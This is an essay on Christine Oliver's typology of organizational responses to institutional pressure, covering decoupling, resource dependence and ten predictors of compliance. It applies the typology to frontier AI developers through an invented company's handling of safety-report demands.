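# How Organizations Respond to Institutional Pressure: Oliver's Typology and the Case of Frontier AI Developers

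## Why organizations face pressure to conform

Institutional theory is a branch of sociology and management research that explains how organizations behave by looking at what the society around them expects. For example, a university has a history department partly because some students want to study history, and partly because people expect a proper university to have one. An institutional pressure is a demand or expectation that an organization behave in a certain way. It can come from the law, a profession, staff, peers or the public. In 1991 the organization theorist Christine Oliver argued that organizations respond to such pressure in ways that range from obedience to open resistance, and she tried to explain when they choose each response. Her argument combined two older theories, one about social rules and one about power.

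### Institutions, fields and legitimacy

In this literature, an institution is a settled social rule, not an organization. In *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, Scott and Davis distinguish three ingredients of institutions: enforced rules, norms that people feel obliged to honour, and shared beliefs so familiar that nobody thinks to question them. A mature institution usually contains all three.

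*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), an article by two Stanford sociologists that prompted much of the later research, contains the standard small example, a No Smoking sign. The sign is meant to stop people smoking, but it also matters legally. Whether or not anyone enforces the smoking ban, an owner who doesn't put up the sign risks a charge of negligence, and in the extreme case the state may close the building. The owner therefore has a reason to put up the sign apart from reducing smoking.

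That owner has to deal with a fire inspectorate, an insurer, the firms that rent the offices and the owners of other buildings. Together they form an organizational field, a set of organizations that deal with and watch one another, including rivals, regulators, suppliers and critics. Researchers first drew the boundaries of fields around a common product or market. Wooten and Hoffman (2017), in *Organizational Fields*, describe a later shift toward drawing them around an issue that the members care about and often fight over. Hoffman's study of the American chemical and petroleum industries, which Scott and Davis summarize, shows why. Before the 1970s those industries faced few environmental controls. By the 1990s companies, government agencies and activists all had leading roles in a field of "industrial environmentalism", and they had to take one another into account even though they still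 disagreed.

The sign gives its owner legitimacy, the general perception that an organization's conduct is proper by the standards of its society. Fernández-Alles and Valle-Cabrera, in *Reconciling institutional theory with organizational theories*, quote Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a "perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable or appropriate. Because legitimacy depends on what onlookers believe, an organization can gain it without doing its work any better.

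Meyer and Rowan thought that legitimacy was worth a lot of money to organizations. Lenders, donors and government agencies support organizations that look legitimate and ask them fewer questions. Once it became normal for large employers to provide medical care at work, insurers and courts began to treat employers without it as negligent, and those employers faced higher premiums and liabilities. Meyer and Rowan also described companies that commission econometric forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers a defence if the plan goes wrong.

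### Three sources of similarity

Organizations that draw on the same social rules should come to resemble one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) set out to explain this resemblance. An older explanation, going back to Max Weber, attributed much of it to competition, which leads rivals to adopt whatever works. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the main force, and they named three processes through which organizations grow alike.

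Coercive pressure comes from parties with the power to punish or to withhold something an organization needs, such as the state. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, also include customers who buy only from suppliers with a recognized quality certificate. Organizations under coercive pressure can help decide what counts as compliance. American equal employment law required employers to bring in people from groups they had long excluded, but it didn't specify how employers could prove they had done so. Wooten and Hoffman, drawing on Lauren Edelman's 1992 study, recount that employers and others in the field promoted the affirmative action office as proof. The government accepted it, and such offices spread widely.

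Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell what will work copy others who seem to know. In one study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, an elite bank looking for practices to borrow copied highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives. This suggests that status and personal connections influence imitation at least as much as proven results do.

Normative pressure comes from beliefs about what is right, and it usually spreads through the professions. People with the same training bring the same idea of good practice to every employer they join, so the pressure can come from an organization's own employees as well as from outsiders. In the chemical and oil companies Hoffman studied, environmental engineers on staff pressed for greener policies.

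Boxenbaum and Jonsson found it difficult to judge how alike organizations become, even after more than three decades of research, because researchers had never agreed on what to measure. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, whose work they discuss, studied public organizations in the United Kingdom and found a high degree of conformity when they measured compliance with pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. DiMaggio himself complained in 1995, in a passage that Wooten and Hoffman quote, that readers had turned the 1983 article into a claim that all organizations become like all others. The evidence that a given pressure spreads a given practice is much firmer than the evidence that whole fields become uniform, and it is the evidence that matters for understanding how organizations respond to pressure.

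### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan gave two reasons why conforming causes problems for organizations. First, social rules are general and may not fit the particular work an organization does. A curriculum that a government sets for every school, for example, may not suit the pupils in one classroom. Second, the rules come from different parts of society and nobody has checked them against each other, so an organization that adopts them all will have offices and programmes that contradict one another.

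Meyer and Rowan (1977) considered four ways an organization could respond when institutional rules conflict with efficiency, and found a problem with each. An organization can refuse the rules, but then it loses the support they bring and may be unable to prove that refusing made it more efficient. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but the outsiders it needs eventually lose patience. Its leaders can admit openly that the official structure doesn't fit the work, but this damages their own legitimacy. They can also promise reform, but this concedes that the present structure is not valid.

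On this account, organizations instead decouple their formal policy from their actual practice. They keep the structure that society expects but let daily work follow practical needs. For example, an organization might post a No Smoking sign in the lobby and keep ashtrays on the back stairs. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates, and that schools play down measures of what their pupils have learned.

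Decoupling lasts only while nobody looks too closely, so Meyer and Rowan expected organizations that decouple to keep inspection to a minimum. They added that accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since trust is less trouble than control. They did not consider decoupling fraud, because staff who believe in the official structure often fix its problems informally and get the work done. Boxenbaum and Jonsson are harsher, arguing that an organization that decouples must avoid close inspection or be exposed as a fraud. The right description seems to depend on whether the informal practice still serves the purpose of the rule.

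From the 1970s to the 1990s, many American corporations felt moral pressure to adopt long-term pay plans that would tie executives' interests to those of shareholders. Westphal and Zajac (1994, cited in Scott and Davis) found that some of these corporations announced a plan but never put it into effect. At the time of the announcement, an outsider could not have distinguished them from the corporations that did.

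### Resource dependence

The other theory Oliver drew on, resource dependence theory, mainly holds that organizations yield to those who control what they need. Its central statement is a book that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik published in 1978. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) dates the theory to the same productive period as Meyer and Rowan's article.

The theory rests on a conception of power that the sociologist Richard Emerson developed for individuals in 1962. Scott and Davis explain in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* that a supplier's power over an organization rises with the importance of what it supplies and falls as other suppliers become available. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so a company can be weak toward its suppliers but strong toward its buyers, and two companies can have power over each other. Their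 running example is the carmaker General Motors and Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. General Motors had to take Fisher's wishes seriously as long as it had no other source of bodies.

Managers who see compliance as a condition of getting a resource will try to reduce what they must concede. They can find other sources or grow, since large organizations can resist demands more easily. They can give the supplier a seat on the board, which researchers call co-optation, or form trade associations and lobby the government to change the rules. The most expensive option is to buy the supplier. Most of these moves limit the organization's freedom. For example, a supplier with a board seat has a say in the board's decisions.

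Werner Nienhüser reviewed the research on resource dependence theory and judged the theory well confirmed (in *Resource Dependence Theory*). The findings that Scott and Davis collect are more mixed. Industries that trade heavily with each other share more directors and have more mergers between their firms, as the theory predicts. The pattern is weaker among individual firms. When a director who linked two companies retired or died, the companies rarely restored the link, and in the 1990s fewer than 5 percent of large corporations had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board. A board seat would have given that executive a large advantage in the next price negotiation. Dependence seems to explain the broad pattern of ties between industries better than it explains which tactic a particular firm will choose.

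### The gap that Oliver saw

Oliver started in 1991 from the premise that institutional theory and resource dependence theory were each weak where the other was strong. Early institutional theorists, as Scott and Davis put it, presumed that organizations would conform, and they treated managers as passive adopters of other people's rules, with little room for choice. Pfeffer and Salancik's managers could bargain, lobby and look for other suppliers, but they did so with parties who controlled something they needed, which left little room for norms. Suppose that no inspector ever visits the building, the insurer never asks about the sign and the tenants don't care. Most owners would presumably still hang the sign because it's what one does, and that is hard to explain by analyzing who holds power over them.

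Institutional theory and resource dependence theory already overlapped. Meyer and Rowan described carmakers that try to shape legal standards for cars, court rulings on manufacturers' liability, and public opinion about what makes a good car. They also listed refusal as a possible response to a rule. Pfeffer had written about legitimacy with John Dowling in a 1975 article, which Meyer and Rowan cited. But neither camp had set out the whole range of responses together with the conditions that favour each.

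Oliver kept the institutionalists' broad view of where pressure comes from and added the idea, from resource dependence theory, that managers have options. Conformity became one of five possible responses, which range from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to manipulation. Scott and Davis credit this kind of work with drawing management scholars to institutional theory, which had given managers no active role. They also caution that some beliefs run so deep that resisting them is "unthinkable", and that institutions help determine which strategies are available to an organization.

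### Frontier AI developers and the demands on them

Most of the research behind these ideas concerns schools, hospitals, city governments and ordinary firms. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a newer and in some ways harder case. They compete closely, and the risks of their technology are still disputed, so the people who make demands on them often disagree about what counts as proper conduct.

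Many of those demands concern safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework might require that if tests show a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must guard the model more tightly against theft and restrict what users can do with it. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, a safety framework is formal structure, which may or may not match what the company does.

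Governments have begun to make such documents legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense. The act also targets decoupling, because a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law.

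Staff have also made demands. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. A resource dependence theorist would expect companies to listen to the signatories, even though they cannot impose fines, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. An institutional theorist would add that many of the signatories' colleagues probably share their idea of responsible work.

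Members of the public are in a weaker position, since most of them supply nothing a developer needs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that anyone could sign. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Their immediate leverage came from the companies' need for legitimacy. They also asked for stronger backing from governments, which they said should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly.

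## The five responses and their fifteen tactics

Oliver divided each of her five responses into three tactics. An invented company, Larkfield, illustrates them here. Larkfield trains AI models, and a government safety agency asks it to publish a safety report on the day it releases each new model. The report should list the dangerous capabilities Larkfield tested for, the results, and the safeguards it added. The agency wants this from every developer, but no law requires it yet.

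### Acquiescence and compromise

Acquiescence means doing what the sender of a demand wants. Its least deliberate form is habit. Larkfield's engineers have always written up their tests before a release, and nobody there has thought of releasing a model without a report. Imitation takes a little more thought. Larkfield's managers don't know what a good safety report contains, so they find one from the most admired laboratory in the field and copy its headings. Oliver used "comply" only for conscious obedience. Larkfield's managers comply when they read the agency's request, consider what they would gain by granting it, and publish everything on the list. She considered this the most active of the three tactics because the organization consciously chooses it.

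All three tactics could produce identical reports. The difference would show only if the agency dropped its request. A company that had complied for the agency's goodwill might then stop publishing, while one that published out of habit would probably continue.

Compromise is partial conformity, which Gutiérrez Rincón describes in *Beyond the internal dynamics of organizational responses to conflicting institutional demands* as an attempt to satisfy every outside expectation in part. A company that balances looks for a version that several parties can accept. If the agency wants full test results but Larkfield's largest customers fear these would show attackers where the model is weak, Larkfield might publish a summary without the details an attacker could use. A company that pacifies meets part of the demand and puts most of its effort into keeping the sender content. For example, Larkfield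 might publish reports for its large models only and pay for an annual conference on model testing. A company that bargains asks for something in return. Larkfield might offer to publish every report if the agency will accept each one thirty days after the release.

### Avoidance

A company that compromises accepts that the demand applies to it, while one that avoids tries to ensure it never has to conform.

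An organization can conceal the fact that it hasn't conformed. Larkfield publishes a report that describes a full set of tests for whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the testers stopped after two days because the release date was close. The American corporations that announced executive pay plans and never put them into effect did much the same thing.

It can also buffer, which means keeping outsiders away from its working operations. Larkfield opens a policy office that writes the reports and answers the agency's questions, and the agency's staff never meet the people who run the tests. The reports can all be true. Buffering combines the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described with the low level of inspection they thought it needed.

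Finally, Larkfield can escape by ending public releases of its models and selling access under private contracts, so there is no release to report on. It could also move to a country where nobody asks for reports.

### Defiance and manipulation

Defiance is open rejection. Larkfield dismisses the demand if it leaves the agency's letter unanswered and releases its next model without a report. Organizations do this when they are confident of keeping their outside support and their legitimacy, according to *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings*. Larkfield challenges the demand if it refuses and says why, perhaps by arguing publicly that the reports measure the wrong things or by disputing the agency's authority in court. In a real case from the same article, some people who work in Canadian addiction agencies for women openly dispute treatment practices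 that others consider evidence-informed, because those practices don't fit their own beliefs about how recovery works.

An attack is more aggressive than a challenge and often targets whoever is applying the pressure. Larkfield's chief executive goes on television and calls the agency's staff failed academics who want to hand the industry to foreign rivals.

Manipulation is an attempt to change the demand or the people who make it. In Oliver's sense of the word, a company can manipulate without deceiving anyone. Larkfield co-opts the agency if it gives the agency's former head a seat on its board in the hope that her old colleagues will become friendlier. It uses influence, which means shaping what other people consider proper, if it works through a trade association to promote a standard under which a two-page summary counts as a safety report. It uses control, the strongest of the fifteen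 tactics, if it persuades the government to transfer the reporting rules to an industry body that Larkfield funds and chairs. Larkfield then decides what a report must contain, a decision that stays with the agency under co-optation and influence.

### Why Oliver put manipulation last

*Feeling the Squeeze*, a study of how firms deal with social and political pressure, quotes Oliver's premise that "organizational behavior may vary from passive conformity to active resistance". Manipulation is the most active of her five responses.

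Oliver placed manipulation last, with even a friendly board appointment ranked beyond an insult on television, because the organization is trying to gain power over the expectation itself or over whoever holds it. An organization can fight a demand without changing it. The agency still wants the same thing after the insult, whereas a successful campaign for the two-page standard changes what it wants from every developer.

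### Classifying a real act

With an invented company the motives are known in advance. Real cases come as press releases, leaked memos and court filings, often about several disputes at once. Four steps make them easier to sort:

1. Name the demand, its sender and the act. "Larkfield resists regulation" is too vague to classify. "In March Larkfield released a model without the report that the agency had asked for" is specific enough.
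2. Ask whether practice changed. Compare what the company does now with what it did before, and with what it claims to do.
3. Ask whether the company tried to change the demand or the people behind it. Consultation responses, draft standards, political donations and board appointments are the usual places to look.
4. Record intent separately from conduct, and write "unknown" where the evidence is missing.

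The first step matters because one act can answer two demands. If Larkfield publishes its full test results, it complies with the agency and defies the customers who wanted secrecy. One episode can also contain several acts that need separate labels. American employers who set up affirmative action offices were complying with equal employment law, at least in form. When they promoted those offices as proof of compliance, they were also influencing what the law would come to mean.

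The second step requires observing the organization more than once. Da Silva and Rossoni (2024), in *How Professional and Market Logics and the Conflict between Institutional Demands Affect Hospital Accreditation Compliance*, studied four Brazilian hospitals through interviews and on-site observation. Accreditation there is voluntary. A hospital must follow the certifying body's protocols to get the certificate, but its staff may stop following them afterward, and the hospital may keep up an appearance of compliance for outsiders until the certificate comes up for renewal. An observer who visited only on the day of certification would record compliance even if it later lapsed.

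The same study shows what an analyst loses by stopping at the second step. Because the Brazilian state puts so little pressure on hospitals to seek accreditation, da Silva and Rossoni reduced Oliver's five responses to three. In conformity, the hospital complies fully; in customization, it meets part of the standard and adapts the rest to its own convenience; in non-conformity, it falls below the minimum. These categories are much easier to apply than Oliver's and may be enough for someone interested in patient care. But a hospital that publicly rejected the standard and one that quietly failed to meet it would both count as non-conforming.

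Intent has its own entry because several of Oliver's tactics depend on it. When Larkfield appoints the former head of the agency, the appointment is public, but whether it counts as co-optation depends on whether Larkfield wanted her influence or her knowledge of testing, and it may well have wanted both. A critic may be certain of the motive, but establishing it takes evidence such as internal emails or sworn testimony, which only sometimes settles the matter.

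### Minimum compliance or concealment

Suppose Larkfield publishes a three-page report that names four tests and calls the results satisfactory, although the agency had asked what the results were. This could be compromise, since the company did part of what the agency wanted, or it could be avoidance.

*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of AI startups, summarizes Oliver by counting both compromise and avoidance as partial compliance, with disguised non-conformity as an example. The grouping is partly reasonable, because the agency gets a document in both cases. But an agency that gets a thin, honest report can see what is missing and ask for it, while an agency that gets a misleading report has no reason to ask.

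A good test is whether a careful reader could tell how much the company left out. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who work on AI governance inside technology companies, makes a similar point, quoting the observation that organizations "sometimes claim to adapt when they in reality do not". The two responses differ in what the company claims to have done. Larkfield's three pages are a compromise if it ran all four tests and says that it is keeping the detailed results private, but they are concealment if it reported "satisfactory" results for a test that nobody finished.

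Vague language is harder to classify. Larkfield might write that it "tests its models rigorously, including for biological risks". This could be true of the company in general, but most readers will assume that it tested this particular model. The company's answer to a direct question can settle the classification. If a journalist asks whether it finished the biological tests on this model, Larkfield is concealing if it falsely says yes, and buffering if it declines to discuss its testing at all.

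Conversely, a company can do everything the agency asked and still defeat the purpose of the request. Workers who can't strike sometimes slow their employer down by following every rule to the letter. Larkfield could similarly publish forty thousand pages of raw test logs that contain every result the agency wanted but have no index. Calling this acquiescence would be strange, since outsiders could see no more of Larkfield's testing than before. Buffering is probably the best label, with a note that the company met the literal terms of the request.

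### Bargaining or influence

Oliver classed bargaining as compromise, although it seems to fit her definition of manipulation. When Larkfield asks for a thirty-day grace period, for example, it is trying to change the demand.

One way bargaining differs from influencing is in whom the result binds. If the agency gives only Larkfield an extra thirty days, the two have struck a bargain, but if Larkfield persuades the agency to rewrite its guidance for every developer, it has influenced the standard. This test works well in an industry with thousands of firms but poorly among frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and the terms an agency agrees with one can easily become the terms for all.

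A better test is whether the company makes its own conformity conditional. Larkfield bargains when it withholds its reports until the agency accepts the delay. If it publishes every report on the day of release while campaigning for a thirty-day rule, it is both complying and influencing, and the two acts get separate entries. Oliver's later work supports keeping them apart. In a 2008 passage reproduced on the web page *Political influence strategy*, she and Ingo Holzinger distinguished compliance from influence, citing earlier research that had treated the two as different forms of political behaviour.

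Some cases will stay unclear. A company may publish on time while hinting that it could stop, and only people who attended the meetings will know how seriously the agency took the hint. Classifying a response as manipulation also doesn't settle whether the company behaved well. If the agency invites comments on its draft rules and Larkfield replies that publishing certain results would help attackers, Oliver's typology counts the reply as influence, a form of manipulation, even though Larkfield may be right.

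### Is one scale enough?

Oliver's order combines several contrasts. Gutiérrez Rincón lists five of them: conforming to resistant, passive to active, preconscious to controlling, impotent to influential, and habitual to opportunistic. A single scale works only if an organization that is far along one of these is also far along the others.

How strongly an organization resists often doesn't match how much effort it makes or how much influence it has. Leaving a letter unanswered is complete resistance and takes no effort, while a two-hundred-page safety report is complete conformity and takes months to write. A small company with no friends in government may attack the agency because it has no influence over it. And a company that puts a critic on its board to win her over may end up conforming more than it planned, because she now has a vote.

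Oliver could reply that by "active" she meant active toward the demand, regardless of how much work a response takes. This explains why manipulation comes last, but it doesn't justify the order of the individual tactics. Oliver ranked dismissing a demand as more active than bargaining over it, even though bargaining is an attempt to change the demand and dismissal leaves it as it was.

Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, classifies corporate responses to protest differently from Oliver, using six categories: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. Prevention has no counterpart in Oliver's list, which covers responses to existing demands.

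The five responses are therefore more useful as categories than as points on a scale. If an analyst scored acquiescence as one and manipulation as five, a company's average score would mean very little. A company that complied with one demand and attacked the sender of another would score near the middle, even though it had not compromised with anyone. It makes more sense to record, for each act, how far the company's conduct met the demand and how hard the company worked to change the demand.

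### Opportunity-seeking

All fifteen tactics rest on the assumption that the demand is a constraint, which the organization accepts, softens, avoids, fights or rewrites. Pedersen and Gwozdz surveyed Nordic fashion companies about social responsibility and argued that some treat a demand as an opportunity instead. They added opportunity-seeking to the list as a response that is neither conformity nor resistance.

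Larkfield could behave this way too. Suppose its sales staff notice that hospitals and banks are more willing to buy from a developer that documents its tests. Larkfield might then publish reports twice as detailed as the agency asked for, advertise them, and sell its testing software to other developers. This is hard to describe as resistance, and it seems to go beyond compliance.

Oliver's scheme can account for much of this if the episode is split into separate acts. Publishing the report is compliance, even if Larkfield expects to gain from it, because expected gains are among the conditions Oliver used to predict how organizations respond. Selling testing software is ordinary business and doesn't answer any demand. If Larkfield then lobbies for a rule that every developer must use its software, it is exercising influence, one of the opportunistic tactics Oliver placed at the active end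 of her scale. She also knew of the contrast behind the objection by 2008, since the passage she wrote with Holzinger quotes other researchers on the difference between firms driven by compliance and firms with more proactive environmental strategies.

Oliver's scheme has no way to record the extra detail in Larkfield's reports. Companies get the label "comply" whether they just meet a demand or do twice as much, although doing more may change what people expect of other companies. If customers come to like Larkfield's long reports, other developers will have to match them, and Larkfield will have raised the standard without lobbying anybody. The simplest fix is to note for each act whether the company fell short of the demand, met it or exceeded it. This keeps the five responses intact and avoids an argument about whether Larkfield's motives were commercial.

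Pedersen and Gwozdz might reasonably find the repair too modest. In their survey, stronger pressure was associated with more opportunity-seeking and less plain compliance. A researcher who classified both as acquiescence would have missed that shift and might have concluded that the extra pressure had no effect.

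## Ten conditions that predict compliance or resistance

Oliver expected an organization's response to depend mainly on "the nature and context of the pressures themselves" (quoted in *Feeling the Squeeze*). On this view, predicting whether Larkfield will publish its safety reports starts with the agency's request, not with the character of Larkfield's managers. The relevant questions are why the agency wants the reports, who else wants something from Larkfield, what the reports would have to contain, how the agency can press its request, and what is happening in the rest of the industry.

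Gutiérrez Rincón labels these five factors cause, constituents, content, control and context. Each contains two predictors, conditions Oliver expected to make resistance more or less likely. Resistance here means any response except acquiescence, so even compromise counts as a mild form of it.

The best argument for this approach is that the same company often responds very differently to different demands. A developer might publish every report a regulator asks for but sue the same regulator over an export rule. Oliver's conditions can explain this better than the company's general sense of responsibility can, because the two demands differ in how much they burden the company and how much they restrict its freedom.

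### Why the pressure exists and who applies it

Oliver distinguished the legitimacy an organization expects to gain by conforming from the economic gains it expects. The blog post *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* (2022) gives pollution and health regulations as examples of pressures that improve an organization's social standing, and accounting and budgeting norms as examples of those that make it more efficient. Resistance should fall as managers expect more of either gain, even if their expectations turn out to be wrong.

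The two gains are hard to tell apart in practice. *Institutionalization of evidence-informed practices in healthcare settings* describes how governments often endorse a new health care practice and also pay for it. A clinic that adopts the practice gains both approval and money, so an outsider can't easily tell which one motivated the clinic.

Multiplicity is the degree to which an organization faces conflicting demands. Oliver expected it to increase resistance, because an organization that fully satisfies one side has to disappoint another. If five agencies want Larkfield to publish its full safety report and five want the report kept secret, Larkfield can't acquiesce to all of them, and it also has an excuse for refusing any of them. Ten agencies that all want the same report put more pressure on Larkfield, but their demands don't conflict, so Larkfield can satisfy them all.

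Dependence on the sender of a demand has the opposite effect. It makes compliance more likely, as resource dependence theory predicts. If Larkfield rents all its computers from one cloud company, and that company insists on a security audit, Larkfield will probably agree. When demands conflict, Gutiérrez Rincón notes, organizations respond according to whose resources they need.

### What the demand contains and how it is pressed

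Organizations resist a demand less when it fits their own goals. Larkfield's engineers want to know whether their models could help someone make a weapon, so they have little reason to resist a request to test for this. A request to stop selling models to armies would meet more opposition if investors had backed the company for its military contracts.

An organization can agree with a demand but lack the equipment or facilities to meet it. Raaijmakers, Vermeulen and Meeus extended Oliver's framework to cover this in *Children Without Bruised Knees*, arguing that managers compare a new requirement with their existing material arrangements as well as with their beliefs. For example, everyone at Larkfield might agree that the company should guard its models against theft, but its data centre may have no lockable rooms. Larkfield would then comply late or in part, and an analyst who looked only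 at its stated goals would not see why.

Organizations are more likely to resist pressure that limits their discretion, because managers dislike losing the power to decide. This is different from a poor fit with goals. If the agency wanted to approve each of Larkfield's releases in advance, Larkfield might object to asking permission even if it would have made the same decision every time.

The two predictors under the heading of control concern how a demand reaches the organization. Legal coercion is how strongly law and sanctions back the demand, and Oliver expected organizations to resist less when it is stronger. She expected the same of voluntary spread, the extent to which other organizations have already adopted a norm without compulsion. As a practice becomes normal, organizations that haven't adopted it start to look strange.

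*Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* disputes this last prediction, arguing that nobody punishes an organization very hard for ignoring a voluntary norm. The objection seems right when few organizations follow the norm, but it is weaker when nearly all do, because the last developer without a published safety framework will have to explain itself to customers and journalists. But then the pressure comes from the developer's potential loss of legitimacy, which Oliver had already included under "cause".

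### The surroundings

Uncertainty is the degree to which managers can't foresee what will happen around them. Oliver thought that uncertain managers would give up the illusion of control and copy others, a response to what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic pressure. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* gives the example of organizations that copied one another's mask policies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also suggests that uncertainty may encourage experiments, and that organizations may copy at first and innovate if the uncertainty continues. If that's right, a study that measured uncertainty on a single date could find either copying or innovation.

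Interconnectedness is the density of relations among the organizations in a field. Norms spread quickly through a dense field, and its members notice when one of them deviates, so Oliver expected less resistance there. Frontier developers are densely connected, since they hire from one another and compete for the same customers.

Uncertainty and interconnectedness are features of a company's environment, so they are usually the same for every demand the company faces at one time. They could help explain why an industry conforms more in one decade than in another, but they can't do much to explain why Larkfield grants one request on Monday and rejects a different one on Tuesday.

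### Does legal coercion raise or lower resistance?

Oliver predicted that organizations would be more likely to resist as legal coercion weakened. The blog post *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* summarizes this correctly, explaining that coercion brings acquiescence because organizations are reluctant to break laws and face the power of the state. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins reverse the prediction, writing that she expected more resistance when the law forces organizations to conform than when a norm spreads voluntarily.

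Coercion and voluntary spread are separate predictors, and a demand can score high on both. For example, several developers had published safety frameworks before California made it a legal duty. Winecoff and Watkins may have treated the two predictors as alternatives, since Oliver expected voluntary norms to produce compliance and a reader could infer that compulsion must do worse.

Their summary still describes something that happens, since a company can obey a law and fight it at the same time, perhaps by publishing every required report while its lawyers argue that the requirement is unconstitutional. Under the classification in the previous section, these are two acts, compliance and a challenge. Oliver's prediction seems sound for compliance but doubtful for the challenge. Larkfield can ignore a request it dislikes but can't safely ignore a law, so it has a better reason to lobby or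 sue over a law.

*Resistance to Multilateral Influence on Reform* offers some evidence that coercion can produce both adoption and opposition. The study examined countries that reformed their electricity industries under conditions attached to loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The lenders' power alone could be enough to bring about a reform, but reforms adopted under such pressure met much greater resistance and were more open to later change. These results come from governments facing loan conditions and may not apply to firms facing statutes. The lenders may also have pressed hardest where a reform was already unpopular, in which case some of the opposition came before the coercion. Even so, the finding is a reason to check when a researcher observed the response, because a country that reformed its electricity industry and undid the reform five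 years later could be counted as an example of either compliance or resistance.

### Scoring two demands on one company

Suppose a new statute requires Larkfield to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A regulator can fine the company if it breaks those rules. In the same month, a coalition of scientists and charities asks Larkfield to pledge not to train a more capable model for a year. No law requires the pledge, and none of Larkfield's five main rivals has signed it.

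The table gives each demand a score on each of Oliver's predictors. "Comply" means the condition favours acquiescence, and "resist" means it favours some other response.

| Predictor | Statutory duty to publish a framework | Voluntary pledge to halt training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected legitimacy | Comply: customers and journalists expect a framework | Comply: Larkfield would win praise as the first to sign |
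| Expected economic gain | Comply: hospitals and banks prefer documented models | Resist: rivals would sell newer models for a year |
| Multiplicity | Resist: the regulator wants detail, large customers want secrecy | Resist: scientists want a halt, investors want faster progress |
| Dependence on the sender | Comply: the state is also a major customer | Resist: the coalition supplies nothing that Larkfield needs |
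| Fit with goals | Comply: Larkfield already tests its models | Resist: Larkfield exists to build more capable models |
| Limits on discretion | Comply: Larkfield chooses its own rules | Resist: Larkfield gives up its most important decision |
| Legal coercion | Comply: a breach brings a fine | Resist: a refusal brings no penalty |
| Voluntary spread | Comply: rivals published frameworks before the law | Resist: no rival has signed |
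| Uncertainty | Comply: nobody knows which capabilities will come next | Comply: the same |
| Interconnectedness | Comply: six developers watch one another closely | Comply: the same |

Nine of the ten conditions favour compliance with the statute, and seven favour resistance to the pledge. Filling in the table forces an analyst to state assumptions that are easy to dispute, even though most people would have guessed the overall result without it. For example, the score for fit with goals depends on which goal counts. If Larkfield's founding charter puts safety ahead of speed, and its managers are committed to that priority, the pledge fits the company's goals and the score changes.

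The statute doesn't have the advantage on every predictor in the table. Larkfield would get more credit for signing a pledge nobody else has signed than for obeying a law that binds everyone, so a manager who cared most about the company's reputation might take the pledge more seriously than the count of three to seven suggests.

### No rule for weighing the predictors

Now suppose the legislature amends the bill so that the regulator, instead of Larkfield, decides which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The regulator's first draft would delay Larkfield's most profitable product. Expected economic gain, fit with goals and limits on discretion would then predict resistance, as multiplicity already does. In total, six conditions would predict compliance and four would predict resistance.

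If every predictor has the same weight, the predictors favor compliance by Larkfield. If discretion and fit with goals each matter three times as much as the others, they favor resistance by eight to six. If legal coercion also matters three times as much, the two sides tie at eight. Oliver gave each predictor a direction but no numerical weight, so her theory doesn't determine which of these results is right. She also rated how likely each of the five responses is under each predictor, but she considered the predictors one at a time, so the ratings don't show how to combine them.

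Adding up scores may be the wrong method because it counts some facts twice. The state appears in the table as both a customer and the source of a fine, so a company that fears the state will score high on both dependence and coercion. Predictors can also change one another's effects. A small fine might leave Larkfield free to weigh its customers' wish for secrecy, while a threat to close the company would make that wish irrelevant. *Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* raises the possibility that a very dense web of connections could make many of the other factors moot, but its only support is a suspicion about conformity during the pandemic.

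*Strategic Response to Institutional Influences on Information Systems Outsourcing* used moderated regression, which suits this problem better because it tests whether the effect of one condition depends on the level of another. The study covered 226 commercial banks, which face both heavy institutional pressure and fierce competition. The banks' tendency to conform or resist varied with competitive conditions, so the same pressure to outsource didn't affect every bank equally. This method requires data on many organizations, but there are only a few frontier developers.

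Without agreed weights, any outcome is easy to explain after the event. In *制度压力下企业战略反应研究述评与展望*, a Chinese-language review of research on corporate responses to institutional pressure, Tu and Song (2016) describe a comparison of Google and the Chinese search company Baidu. The Chinese government required both to control information online. Google issued a public statement and left the mainland market. Baidu strengthened its relationship with the government, and its reputation among local users improved.

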